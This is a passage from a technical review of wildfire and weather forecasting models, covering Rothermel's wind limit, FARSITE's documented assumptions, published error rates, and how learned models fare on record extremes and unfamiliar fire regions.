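Under the original limit, the wind can rise from 2.6 to 20 km/h without changing the forecast, because the software calculates the wind factor from the limiting wind speed instead of the real one. A learned model with clipped inputs would flatten the forecast in the same way, but in the physics-based model anyone with the manual can find the step that causes it.

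### Why Rothermel and his colleagues rejected the limit

Andrews and colleagues re-examined the Tasmanian fires and found other reasons why they might have slowed. McArthur had assumed continuous, fully dried grass. Grass sampled elsewhere in southern Tasmania before and after the fires was only 50 to 80% dried out, and a vegetation map shows forest and woodland mixed with the grassland. Some of the fires were up to 50 kilometres from the weather station that supplied the wind speed. All 24 data points also came from a single afternoon, so any peculiarity of that day affected them all.

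Later grassfires did not slow down in strong wind. Three Australian fires spread at 280 to 380 metres a minute in winds of 47 to 53 km/h, stronger than the wind in which McArthur's fires had begun to slow. The Wangary fire of 2005 reached 245 metres a minute. Some fires spread much faster than the equation predicts with either limit in place. When Andrews and colleagues ran the equation without a limit and treated part of the grass as still green, it gave lower speeds, closer to those in Tasmania.

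Nobody sampled the grass around Hobart on the day of the fires, so the reanalysis used standard values for fuel and moisture. The paper says that spread may stop increasing at some wind speed, but that there is no adequate basis for specifying that speed. It recommends imposing neither limit and instead capping the fire's speed at the effective midflame wind speed, which combines wind and slope. In extremely dry conditions on flat ground, only two of the 53 standard fuel types reach that cap. Andrews adds that laboratory tests in winds of 60 miles an hour, reported to her in 2016, also showed no sign of a limit.

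The limit also makes forecast speeds too low, which gives analysts another reason to drop it. Crews can usually recover more easily from a forecast that was too fast than from one that was too slow. An error in the speed also affects other outputs. BehavePlus, a US program for calculating fire behaviour at a single point, uses the speed to calculate flame length and the size of the safety zones where firefighters can shelter.

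### Whether the software tells the user

BehavePlus can show the user that the wind has passed the limit. Andrews (2009), in *BehavePlus fire modeling system, version 5.0*, describes an output called "Maximum Effective Wind Exceeded?", which reads "Yes" or "No" and is available whether or not the user chooses to impose the limit. But it is one of the program's 189 variables, and the user selects which outputs to show. The manual suggests that someone who turns the limit off might want to look at this output. An analyst who doesn't know about the limit has little reason to select it.

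As of 2018, according to Andrews, two other programs, FARSITE and FlamMap, which simulate fire across a landscape, always imposed the limit. An older set of printed charts marked the limit with a dashed line, so the user could see it and decide whether to read past it. A newer set stops at the limit.

The Forest Service has since replaced BehavePlus with Behave7. USDA Forest Service's *Behave7* describes a version rewritten to use FlamMap's code for surface and crown fires, so the two programs give consistent results. An analyst who moves to Behave7 should therefore check how it treats the limit before relying on a forecast for a windy day in light grass. Behave7 also has a guided mode that takes users through their choices step by step and prevents mistakes instructors often see in courses.

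### What FARSITE leaves out

FARSITE uses Rothermel's equation to draw the perimeter of a growing fire. It treats each point on the current perimeter as the start of a small elliptical fire, and the outline of all the ellipses becomes the next perimeter. This method, called Huygens' principle, comes from the study of light waves. The program's *Limitations and Assumptions (technical documentation)* lists the assumptions behind it and discusses which are probably false.

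One assumption is that fire spreads as an ellipse under uniform conditions. Modellers chose the ellipse mainly for mathematical convenience, though one comparison found that it fitted observed fires as well as more complicated shapes. The assumption fails where vegetation grows in widely spaced clumps, because a fire there may spread only downwind and burn a rectangular strip.

FARSITE also assumes that each point on the perimeter spreads independently of the shape of the front, which is true of light waves but not of fire. The radiation ahead of a long line of flame falls off in proportion to distance, whereas the radiation from a single point falls off with the square of distance, so a long front heats the fuel ahead of it more strongly. This matters most when the wind shifts and turns the long side of a fire into its leading edge. The real fire should then differ in shape from the simulated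 one, but nobody had established by how much in practice.

Embers can start new fires far ahead of the main one, which is known as spotting. FARSITE calculates spotting only from torching trees, which burn individually. It applies the same calculation when fire spreads through the treetops as a continuous front. That kind of fire lofts larger embers higher and carries them further, so the simulated spotting distance is likely to be too short.

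FARSITE isn't meant to simulate plume-dominated fires, in which rising heat changes the surrounding wind enough to drive the fire's behaviour. It takes its wind from a file or a separate wind model, and the simulated fire can't alter that wind. It can run up to 5,000 fires at once, but neighbouring fires don't draw each other in as real ones can. FARSITE can still draw a perimeter for a plume-dominated fire from the wind it has, so the user has to recognise the problem from other evidence. BehavePlus can help, because its outputs include a ratio of the fire's power to the wind's power and an answer to the question "Wind-Driven Fire?".

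### Tracing a bad forecast to its cause

Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, name three main sources of error: unsuitable models, inaccurate relationships within a model, and wrong input data. An analyst can look for each by changing one thing at a time and comparing the new forecast with what the fire did.

Suppose an analyst forecasts a fire in short, dry grass on flat ground, with a midflame wind of 10 km/h and a fuel moisture of 8%, and the fire spreads four times as fast as predicted. The easiest thing to check is the inputs. Using the wind factors that Andrews and colleagues give for this grass, 33.6 at 10 km/h and 141.2 at 20 km/h, a doubling of the wind multiplies the spread by

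(1 + 141.2) / (1 + 33.6) = 4.1

If a nearby weather station recorded wind twice as strong as forecast, that would explain the whole error. Moisture has much less effect. If the grass stops burning at 12% moisture, lowering its moisture from 8% to 4% raises the predicted spread by only about a third. The analyst can therefore rule out a moisture error of that size as the sole cause without new data from the fire.

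The wind limit can make this test misleading. At 8% moisture, the original limit for this grass is 12.6 km/h. If the program imposes that limit, entering the correct wind of 20 km/h would multiply the forecast by about 1.6, and the remaining error would look like a fault in the fuel map or a missing process.

If the inputs were right, the analyst can examine the parameters. FARSITE lets users multiply the predicted speed in each fuel type by an adjustment factor, which they estimate from how the fire has already behaved. When a fire crosses a mixture of fuels, its average speed R depends on the speed in each one:

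1/R = Σ p_i / R_i

The sum runs over the fuels, and p_i is the share of the distance that the fire travelled through fuel *i*. Suppose a fire averaged 12 metres a minute along a path that was 60% grass and 40% shrubs, and crews timed it at 6 metres a minute in the shrubs. Its speed in the grass must then have been 36 metres a minute. If FARSITE predicted 24, the adjustment factor for grass would be 1.5.

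A factor like this corrects the predicted speed but doesn't show why it was wrong, and the correction may not last. *Limitations and Assumptions* gives the example of a cold front. The wind may be more variable after the front passes, so a factor estimated beforehand no longer fits. An analyst who tuned a model to the morning's fire can therefore face a distribution shift by the afternoon.

A process missing from the model often leaves signs in the observed fire that no single adjustment can reproduce. If observers map burning patches well ahead of the perimeter, with unburned ground in between, the likely cause is spotting, in which wind-carried embers start new fires. The analyst could raise the adjustment factor until the simulated front reaches those patches on time, but the forecast would still fail at the next river if embers carried the fire across and the simulated front stopped there.

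Some errors come from how the software calculates. *Limitations and Assumptions* describes an abrupt shift in calculated fuel moisture at 2 p.m., when FARSITE switches calculation methods. An analyst who saw the fire's predicted speed jump at exactly that hour would have good reason to suspect the software before suspecting a change in the weather.

An analyst cannot always find out why a forecast was wrong. Different errors can produce the same forecast, so a single observed speed may not show whether the wind reading was too low or the fuel description was wrong. Fires also vary a great deal under steady conditions. Cruz and Alexander cite experiments in shrubland in which a fire's highest speed was 1.8 to 5.9 times its average over runs of 200 to 400 metres. Even in the laboratory, repeated burns of the same fuel can differ by 20% for no known reason. Because of this variation, a forecast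 may be wrong about a three-minute run even when the model and its inputs are sound.

### When houses are the fuel

Fuel maps for physics-based fire models commonly class built-up land as unburnable, so a simulated fire stops at the edge of town. An analyst can see from the map's legend why a simulation would miss the house-to-house spread in fires such as Lahaina, even if the analyst cannot model that spread.

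Rothermel's equation cannot represent a house well. It needs a fuel model, a list of numbers such as the weight, depth and fineness of the vegetation. As Andrews explains, Albini's revision gives a weighting of zero to pieces more than three inches thick, which would exclude the heavy timbers of a building. The fuel must also lie within about six feet of the ground. The equation does not account for windows breaking, embers entering a roof or one wall heating the next.

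As a stopgap, a modeller can mark a neighbourhood as burnable and give it a fuel model meant for vegetation, or an invented one that makes fire spread at a chosen speed. FARSITE's documentation similarly suggests that adjustment factors and custom fuel models can approximate the speed of some kinds of spread that the program doesn't simulate, such as burning debris rolling downhill. An urban fuel model of this kind removes the false barrier at the edge of town, but the forecast still doesn't account for the distance between houses or the material of their roofs, and it can't show which house will ignite next.

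Someone also has to choose the speed, and the evidence for it would come from the few past urban fires, which burned in particular towns on exceptionally windy days. A forecast for a different town would depend on a handful of unusual cases, much as a learned model's would. But here the fuel map labels the neighbourhood as a stand-in, so an informed reader can tell which part of the forecast to trust least.

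### How large the errors usually are

Cruz and Alexander gathered every suitable test they could find of models that predict how fast a fire spreads. The tests provided 49 datasets containing 1,278 pairs of predicted and observed speeds, from grassland, shrubland, logging debris and several kinds of forest. All the observations came from outdoor fires that the modellers had not used to build the model under test. The survey covered 13 models, all empirical or semi-empirical, and 30 of the 49 comparisons involved Rothermel's equation.

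For each dataset, they calculated the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between predicted and observed speed as a percentage of the observed speed.

| Mean absolute percentage error | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| 30% or less | 7 |
| 31 to 50% | 9 |
| 51 to 75% | 26 |
| 76% or more | 7 |

Prediction errors ranged from 20% on the best datasets to 310% on the worst. Only 35 predictions, or 3%, came within 2.5% of the observed speed. Cruz and Alexander suggest an error of 35% as a reasonable standard for a model with accurate inputs, and eight of the comparisons met it. They expect larger errors in live operations, where the wind must also be forecast.

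Models underpredicted the fire's speed in 64% of individual cases, and underprediction was the more common error in 37 of the 49 datasets. On average, underpredictions were about half the observed speed and overpredictions were nearly double it. The percentage errors were larger for overpredictions partly because a prediction can't fall more than 100% below the observed speed but can exceed it by any amount.

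Early tests of FARSITE found the opposite bias, with predictions too fast in every fuel type. The two results may reflect different uses of the same equation. Most of the datasets in the survey came from experimental fires, where researchers could measure the wind and fuel on site and time a single run. FARSITE applies one average wind and one fuel description to a whole area, while the real wind shifts and slows the fire's forward progress. *Limitations and Assumptions* offers this as one explanation, alongside errors in the input data. An analyst can't correct forecasts by adding a fixed percentage for "Rothermel bias", because the direction of the bias depends on how the program uses the equation.

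The survey also found that two models did not become biased or less reliable above the range of the data used to build them. Each was tested separately on experimental fires and on wildfires, and the wildfires were drier, windier and faster than any fires the modellers had used. One model, for fires in the crowns of conifer forests, was built from fires that spread at up to 51 metres a minute, and its test wildfires reached 107. The other, for eucalypt forest, was built from fires of up to 23 metres a minute, and its test wildfires reached 175.

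Their average errors did rise, from 26% to about 50% for the conifer model and from 35% to 54% for the eucalypt model. Cruz and Alexander attribute the rise to uncertainty about the weather and fuel at the wildfires. Two models are a small sample, and Cruz led the development of one of them. Still, the result is evidence against the simple claim that only physics-based models can extrapolate, because these two models are empirical. Their developers chose curves for wind and moisture that kept rising or falling at about the right rate beyond the data.

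A modeller can also choose the wrong curve. Andrews and colleagues report that outdoor fires tend to speed up roughly in proportion to the wind, with an exponent near 1. A curve with an exponent of 2 might fit moderate winds equally well but predict that a fire in a gale will move faster than the wind. The neural networks that Xu and colleagues tested also failed on curved relations beyond their training data, but a modeller who writes an equation can see the exponent and compare it with those from other fires.

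### Checking a fluid-dynamics simulation

The survey included no fluid-dynamics simulations, because researchers had rarely tested them against field data. Like Rothermel's equation, these simulations rely on constants that come from experiments. The constants are used in approximations for turbulence smaller than the grid and for how solid fuel turns into gas. A user has to consider whether the experiments resemble the fire being simulated.

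Engineers who simulate fires in buildings answer this with dimensionless numbers, ratios whose units cancel out. Two fires of different sizes can behave alike if their ratios match, so a small experiment can sometimes stand in for a large fire. The ratio behind Rothermel's wind limit is one example, as it compares the power of the wind with the power of the fire. Another is the fire Froude number:

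Q* = Q / (ρ · c · T · √g · D^(5/2))

Q is the fire's total heat output, D is its width and g is the acceleration due to gravity, while ρ, c and T are the density, heat capacity and temperature of the surrounding air. In ordinary air, with Q in kilowatts and D in metres, the formula becomes roughly Q / (1,100 · D^(5/2)). A low value means a wide fire with flames that are short for its width.

Take an invented simulation whose developers tested it against experiments with Q* between 0.4 and 2.4. A user wants to simulate a burning timber stack two metres across that releases 6,000 kilowatts:

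Q* = 6,000 / (1,100 × 2^(5/2)) = 0.96

This falls within the tested range. Now the user simulates a stack 20 metres across that gives off the same heat per square metre. It releases 600,000 kilowatts, and

Q* = 600,000 / (1,100 × 20^(5/2)) = 0.30

This is below the range the experiments covered, even though the material and the intensity are the same. The simulation may still be accurate, but the experiments no longer support it. The user could look for tests on wider fires, or check how much the result changes when the uncertain constants vary.

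The program would finish in both cases and return temperatures and flame heights that look equally reasonable. The check works only if the user knows the tested range and does the calculation. Like any check on one value at a time, it can also miss an unfamiliar combination of values. Checking a wildfire simulation requires further numbers for wind, slope and fuel spacing. The large experiments that could set their ranges are expensive and hard to carry out in strong wind.

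### What "diagnosable" means

A failure is diagnosable if an informed user can trace it to a specific input, parameter or omission, and can test that explanation by changing only that one thing. The wind limit meets this definition. Andrews and colleagues could identify the 1967 data behind the limit, the fuel it assumed, the error in the algebra and the programs that used the limit.

Learned models allow part of this. An analyst can correct a wrong wind speed and run a neural network again, just as with Rothermel's equation, and can vary the inputs to see which ones matter. But if the inputs were right, the analyst can't trace the error in the same way, because the network has no term for wind to compare with a wind-tunnel test. Nor does any document list the processes the network leaves out, since its developers never decided individually which ones to omit.

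But a diagnosable failure can stay hidden for a long time. A forecast of 0.2 metres a minute in sparse grass looks believable even though the program has discarded most of the wind. Rothermel himself found the mistake in the derivation, after 41 years. Every step had been open to inspection, but his 1972 report only summarised how he derived the limit.

Diagnosis also requires timely access to someone with the right knowledge. The USDA Forest Service's *Behave* directs users with questions to local colleagues who know how fires behave in the area, because its help desk staff cannot answer questions about modelling. During a fire, the person running the program may not be able to reach such a colleague. A learned copy of a simulator is also harder to correct. A surrogate trained on FARSITE's output could reproduce the flat forecasts above the wind limit, but its developers could not remove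 them by changing a line of code. They would have to correct the simulator, rerun the training fires and retrain the surrogate.

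## What tests show when weather and fires depart from the record

A model's inner workings give reasons to expect errors in unfamiliar conditions, but tests are needed to show how large the errors are and which kind of model makes them. The most direct comparison comes from weather forecasting, where learned and physics-based models forecast the same days and can be checked against decades of data. Weather forecasts also matter for fire, because an error in the forecast wind leads to an error in the fire's predicted spread. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on weather that broke local records.

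### How to define a record

The learned models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves equations for how the atmosphere evolves. The learned models trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather on a grid of quarter-degree cells. For each cell *s* and calendar month *m*, the heat record is

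r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times *t* in month *m* from 1979 to 2017

Here x(s, t) is the temperature in cell s at time *t*. A later temperature breaks the record if it exceeds r(s, m). Wind records are defined the same way, and cold records use the minimum. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

These figures count each cell and time separately, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands of records. They are still a tiny share of the year's readings. There were two readings a day in each of 244,450 cells, and heat records made up about 0.09% of them, so a model could do badly on every heat record with little effect on its average score.

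A record in this sense is new only for one place and month. A record January temperature in Oregon may be cooler than an ordinary July day there, and the model's training data include much hotter days in deserts. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 also came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which may already have included values as extreme as some of the "records", and that should have made its task easier.

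### Learned models lead on ordinary weather and trail on records

Zhang and colleagues scored each forecast by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times.

The order reversed for record heat, cold and wind, where HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were the same. Fire analysts work mostly with forecasts for the next few hours or days, where the learned models fell furthest behind.

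Testing only on days that turned out extreme can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, and it also identified records with higher precision at the same recall.

Another possible problem is that the main comparison judged the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own estimate of current conditions. HRES kept its lead when the researchers judged both it and the operational learned models against the HRES estimate. However, the number of winds counted as unprecedented depends heavily on the data used to define them. It rose from 53,345 to 338,235 with the switch, possibly because HRES has a finer grid.

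### A soft cap near the old record

The learned models underestimated the heat on record hot days and the cold on record cold days. They also forecast too few records of all three kinds. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

A cap would produce this pattern. If a model never forecasts above the old record, its forecast is too low by at least the margin by which the temperature breaks that record. With an old record of 38°C, the error is at least 2 degrees on a day that reaches 40°C and at least 5 on a day that reaches 43°C. Zhang and colleagues describe the cap as soft, and the learned models did forecast some records. For cold records, the error of HRES stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. For heat and wind records, HRES tended mildly to forecast too low.

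Smoothing may also cause part of the shortfall. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which flattens sharp peaks in wind even when they lie within its training range. If smoothing were the only cause, GraphCast should also have done poorly on more moderate extremes, but earlier tests found that it beat physics-based models on them.

The learned models' forecasts of when and where records would fall were also positively correlated with each other. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since two accurate models would also agree, but the models' errors also share a direction, which is stronger evidence. Agreement among three learned forecasts of a windstorm may therefore give an analyst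 little added reassurance, because all three could be too low.

### Evidence of error and evidence of overconfidence

Zhang and colleagues measured the error of models that give a single value for each place and time. Because these models give no range or probability, the results cannot show whether the models were overconfident.

Suppose a model forecasts 39°C and the temperature reaches 43°C, an error of 4 degrees. A 90% range of 38 to 40°C would have excluded that temperature, while a range of 33 to 45°C would have included it and shown the reader that it was possible. A single miss would not prove overconfidence, since one in ten outcomes should fall outside a 90% range. To establish overconfidence, a researcher has to check many forecasts and find that the ranges contain the outcome less than 90% of the time.

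A large error is still a problem when the forecast has no range, because the operator sees a single number presented the same way on a record day as on any other. Such a forecast needs an estimate of uncertainty, whereas one with a badly calibrated range might need recalibration.

Newer probabilistic weather models produce a range of possible forecasts, and their developers claim that they capture extremes better. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in Zhang and colleagues' study, describing the models tested there as an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same ERA5 data, but their study didn't test this. It also left out rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

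### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Learned models and HRES differ in many ways besides their training data, so Zhang's comparison cannot isolate the effect of leaving extremes out of that data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues isolated it by changing only the training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a weather network from NVIDIA. For one version, they used data from 1979 to 2015 but removed every sample containing a Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone anywhere in the world. They tested this version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

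The version trained on all the data predicted that these storms would intensify. So did a version trained without some randomly chosen samples, which makes a general loss of data an unlikely explanation for what followed. The version that had never seen a major cyclone failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every member of its ensemble predicted a weakening storm. The lowest pressure it forecast never fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas the pressure in ERA5 reached 960. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm.)

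The model's training data did include comparably low pressures and strong winds, in storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the relation between the two, which is tight in tropical storms but looser at middle latitudes, where the seasons and large-scale weather patterns also affect it. Because only the tropical combination of values was unfamiliar, a check on the range of each input would not have flagged these storms.

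This experiment comes closer than Zhang's to measuring confidence, because forecasters read disagreement within an ensemble as uncertainty. For Hurricane Lee, the ensemble gave no sign that the storm might strengthen. Sun and colleagues describe the model as "confidently" predicting mild conditions. The word fits that forecast, but one storm can't show whether the ensemble is well calibrated. That would require knowing how often its range contained the outcome across many storms, which their account doesn't include.

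Two other versions were trained without the major cyclones from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both could still forecast strong storms in that basin, though less well than the fully trained version. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about cyclones that did not depend on location.

The rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024 may be a similar case. It was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues cite this forecast as a sign that a learned model can predict a local extreme whose dynamics resemble those of past extremes elsewhere.

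The results for record temperatures limit how much we can expect examples from other places to help. Those records were local too, and many of the temperatures must have been ordinary somewhere else, but the learned models still fell short. The cyclone experiment suggests that examples from other places reduce the error without removing it, which could reconcile the findings. Dubai is also a single event, and a model that usually underpredicts extremes can get one right. For fire, experience from other regions may help with a kind of fire that is new to one area, but it probably can't make up for a kind that is missing from the data altogether.

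### Fire models in new places

Tests of learned fire models mostly change the place or the year. They seldom isolate weather more extreme than any in the training data, so they are better evidence of how a model transfers to new places and years than of how it performs in such weather.

*From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* reports how well a network trained on one of two fire collections, WSTS+ and AFSeq, forecast fires in the other. WSTS+ covers the United States, while AFSeq covers eight countries in the Americas and southern Europe and has smaller, shorter fires. The score is average precision, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds.

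| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFSeq | 0.354 | 0.238 | 33% |
| WSTS+ | 0.429 | 0.343 | 20% |

The network kept some skill when trained on either collection and tested on the other. On AFSeq, using today's fire map as tomorrow's forecast scores about 0.124, roughly half the score of the network trained on US fires. When trained on both collections, the network scored 0.346 and 0.416, close to its best on each. Scores varied widely between test splits, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but a second type of network also lost skill in both directions.

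These transfer tests used only satellite measurements, vegetation and the fire's current position as inputs. The researchers left out weather because the two collections take it from different sources. The results therefore don't show how the network would respond to an unfamiliar wind.

The researchers also trained the network on two regions of AFSeq and tested it on the third. When they left South American fires out of the training data, the network's score on those fires fell from 0.364 to 0.206. For southern Europe and the United States, the score fell by about 0.04, which is less than it varied between splits. A new region can therefore lower the score a lot or hardly at all, and its distance from the training fires is unlikely to predict which. South America includes Bolivian forest and Argentine savanna, which may have had few counterparts in the other two regions.

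These figures all measure how well the network ranked pixels, not whether its probabilities were accurate. As reported earlier, a network trained only on WSTS+ represented 95% of the AFSeq samples near fires in its training data. A network can thus lose a third of its average precision on fires it represents as mostly similar to its training data, so a detector that relies on that representation might not flag them.

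### New regions and a new season in Canada

Ettahri and colleagues separated the effects of place and time. They kept two regions out of training, one in western and one in eastern Canada, and excluded every fire within 50 kilometres of them. They also reserved all of 2024. This gave three test sets, on which they compared networks with a rule that expands yesterday's fire by one pixel in every direction, scoring each by the area under its precision-recall curve.

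| Test set | One-pixel rule | U-Net | U-TAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, familiar regions | 0.164 | 0.285 | 0.352 |
| 2017–2023, new regions | 0.127 | 0.218 | 0.306 |
| 2024, new regions | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.259 |

U-Net is an image network that sees one day of data, and U-TAE sees three. (The three-day sets contain slightly fewer fires.)

The U-Net's score fell by almost a quarter between the first row and the second, but the rule's score fell by about as much. The U-Net scored 1.7 times as high as the rule in both rows, so much of the fall seems to reflect fires that were harder to forecast by any method. In the third row it scored only 1.2 times as high, which is better evidence that the network itself had lost skill. U-TAE still scored 1.8 times as high as the rule, suggesting that a few days of a fire's history can partly make up for an unfamiliar setting.

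Some inputs made predictions worse in new regions. Ettahri and colleagues trained separate U-Nets on the burned area plus one other group of inputs. With maps of forest structure, such as tree height and species, the network scored 0.243 in familiar regions in 2024 but 0.123 in new ones, which was worse than the one-pixel rule. With satellite images, it scored 0.199 in familiar regions and 0.188 in new ones, slightly better than the 0.175 that the U-Net given every input scored in new regions. A plausible explanation is that the network relied on patterns in forest structure that held only in the training regions.

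The networks also did worse further from the fire's existing edge. U-TAE's score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.530 for growth within 90 metres to 0.165 for growth beyond 360 metres. Long runs are the most likely to surprise a crew, and averages that include the slow growth near the edge can hide this weakness.

The benchmark doesn't test an unprecedented season, because fires from 2023, Canada's record year, were in the training data. Training a model only on fires up to 2022 and testing it on 2023 would be a more direct test. The benchmark also has no test set drawn from the same regions and years as the training data, so it can't measure how much skill the networks lost between familiar conditions and 2024.

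In another experiment, Ettahri and colleagues used a different network and held out each of ten regions in turn. The network's average score was 0.304, slightly higher than its 0.285 on the 2024 season. The researchers caution against comparing the two scores directly, but the results do show that a new region need not be harder than a new year. These tests all measured accuracy and ranking, so they can't show whether the models were overconfident.

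### A test outside California, with the criteria set in advance

*FireGraphNet* (Paulvannan Kanmani, Esparza and Mostafavi, 2026) reports the most encouraging transfer result. Its model divides the land into hexagons about a kilometre across and estimates which ones will burn in the next 12 hours. It covers only hexagons within five rings of the fire's edge, or about 4.5 kilometres. A graph neural network passes information between neighbouring hexagons, including whether the wind blows from one towards the other and whether the ground rises between them.

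The researchers trained the model on California fires, then tested it on three fires in Oregon, one in Washington and one in Colorado. Before the test, they wrote down two criteria for success. The model's average precision had to be at least 1.5 times that of a simple rule that ranks hexagons by their distance from the fire, and the model had to score above the rule once a fire was at least 12 hours old. They ran the test once, so they could not adjust the model until it passed, and the written criteria prevented them from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards.

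The model met both criteria. Outside California, it scored 1.62 times as high as the distance rule, compared with 1.92 times in California. The ratio ranged from 1.12 on Colorado's East Troublesome fire to 3.22 on Oregon's Santiam Complex. The model's raw score was higher outside California, 0.096 against 0.071, but a larger share of the hexagons burned there, which makes a high score easier to reach. Comparing each score with the distance rule corrects for much of that difference.

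The model's advantage over the distance rule disappeared early in the out-of-state fires, when a forecast would have been most urgent. In the first 48 hours, it scored 1.01 times as high as the rule, compared with 1.95 times over the same period in California. In the first 12 hours of the out-of-state fires, it scored only 0.86 times as high. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues note that satellites often detect a fire late, so its first recorded perimeter can lag well behind its true extent.

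The five-ring limit also excluded many of the longest runs from the test. Outside California, 28% of the newly burned hexagons lay beyond the limit, and in the East Troublesome fire 42% did. The model could not predict those hexagons, and the scoring did not count them as misses. So the test shows that the model's skill at ranking nearby ground carried over to other states, but it does not cover much of the fastest spread.

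### What FireGraphNet's probabilities show

FireGraphNet is one of the few tests here that measure calibration as well as error. On the California test fires, the best-calibrated graph network had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.329 for an image network trained on the same hexagons. The two networks ranked the hexagons about equally well, so a ranking score would not have shown which one gave better probabilities.

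Even the better figure is poor for such a rare event. Only 1.65% of the hexagons burned, so probabilities that were too low could account for at most 1.65 points of the 9.3-point average gap, and most of the gap must come from probabilities that were too high. The mean squared error of the network's probabilities was 0.035. Giving every hexagon the same 1.65% chance would lower the error to 0.016, but that forecast would be useless for deciding where to look. The researchers state that the probabilities need calibration on separate data before use, and they present the output mainly as a ranked map.

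By contrast, in the published example from outside California, the model was too confident that ground would not burn. One forecast for Oregon's Bootleg fire gave the hexagons an average burn probability of 3%, but 16% of them burned. The model still ranked the ground on the fire's eastern flank as relatively likely to burn, and much of it did.

This is direct evidence of overconfidence on an unfamiliar fire, but it comes from one 12-hour period. The main out-of-state results measure only ranking, so they cannot show whether the model was also overconfident on the other fires. The contrast with California illustrates a practical difficulty, because a correction that lowers probabilities where they are too high would make them worse where they are already too low.

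### Whether physics-based fire models would do better

None of these fire studies repeated Zhang's comparison with an operational fire simulator. Ettahri and colleagues tested a simple simulation in which fire spreads from cell to cell according to wind, slope and vegetation. It scored 0.145 on the hardest test set, almost the same as the one-pixel rule and below the U-Net's 0.175. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues tried a formula that favours downwind and uphill spread, as Rothermel's equation does. It did worse than ranking by distance, but they had set its weights by hand without tuning them.

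Neither can substitute for a simulator run by an analyst with local fuel data and adjustment factors. The success of HRES doesn't settle how a fire simulator would compare with a learned model, because HRES solves equations for the atmosphere, while operational fire models rely on fitted equations whose forecasts of how fast a fire spreads are often wrong by more than half. A fair test would give a learned model and a simulator the same forecast weather for fires more extreme than any in the training data, and would score both their error and their stated uncertainty.

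### Surrogates and the simulators they copy

A surrogate's error has two parts:

surrogate − fire = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − fire)

Developers usually test how closely the surrogate matches the simulator, because they have millions of simulated fires to compare with. Suppose a simulator leaves out wind-carried embers and predicts that a fire will run 2 kilometres. The surrogate predicts 2.1 kilometres, but the real fire runs 6. The surrogate is within 5% of the simulator but 65% short of the real fire. Training on more simulated fires could bring the surrogate closer to the simulator, but it would not correct the shortfall, because those simulations also leave out embers.

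Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues gave their Canadian hazard surrogate Québec's landscape with British Columbia's weather. They did not run the simulator, BurnP3+, on the same inputs, so they did not test whether the surrogate would match it. Even a perfect match would not have shown whether Québec's forests would burn that way.

Developers can check a surrogate on an invented combination of terrain and weather by running the simulator, whereas a model trained on real fires has no real fire to be checked against. A BurnP3+ run that takes more than a day is slow for an emergency but practical for a planning study. An agency could therefore check a sample of unfamiliar cases before relying on the surrogate for them.

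A surrogate that copies only a simulator's main output can also lose the simulator's warnings. BehavePlus can report that the wind has passed the limit in Rothermel's equation, but a surrogate trained only on BehavePlus's spread rates would not. Developers could train the surrogate to predict the warning too, but that prediction might also fail on unfamiliar inputs. They could more safely calculate the warning from the original formula and show it beside the surrogate's forecast.

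### What physics in the training can restore

Some researchers try to improve extrapolation by building physical laws into a learned model. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's winds and pressures violated gradient-wind balance, a basic relation between the two in a tropical cyclone. They suggest that stricter physical constraints might help, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues consider physics-informed networks promising, along with hybrid models that replace only parts of a physical model with learned components.

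In physics-informed training, the loss includes a penalty for breaking a chosen equation. For a fire, let φ be a number at every point on the map that is negative where the ground has burned, positive where it hasn't, and zero at the fire's edge. If the edge moves outward at speed *R*, φ obeys

∂φ/∂t + R · |∇φ| = 0

The first term is how fast φ changes at a fixed point, and |∇φ| is how steeply it changes across the map. The training loss becomes

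L = L_data + λ · average of (∂φ/∂t + R · |∇φ|)²

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers can calculate the penalty without observations of a fire, so they can apply it to wind speeds outside the record. At those speeds, it pushes the network to move the fire's edge at a speed consistent with *R* and not to predict burned patches that the fire has no path to.

But the equation doesn't supply *R*, the rate of spread. If *R* comes from Rothermel's equation, the network takes on that equation's assumptions and any wind limit in the software. If another network learns *R* from past fires, it has to extrapolate to the stronger wind. Spotting also breaks the rule that fire spreads from its existing edge, so a strict penalty for breaking it could push a network away from the correct forecast.

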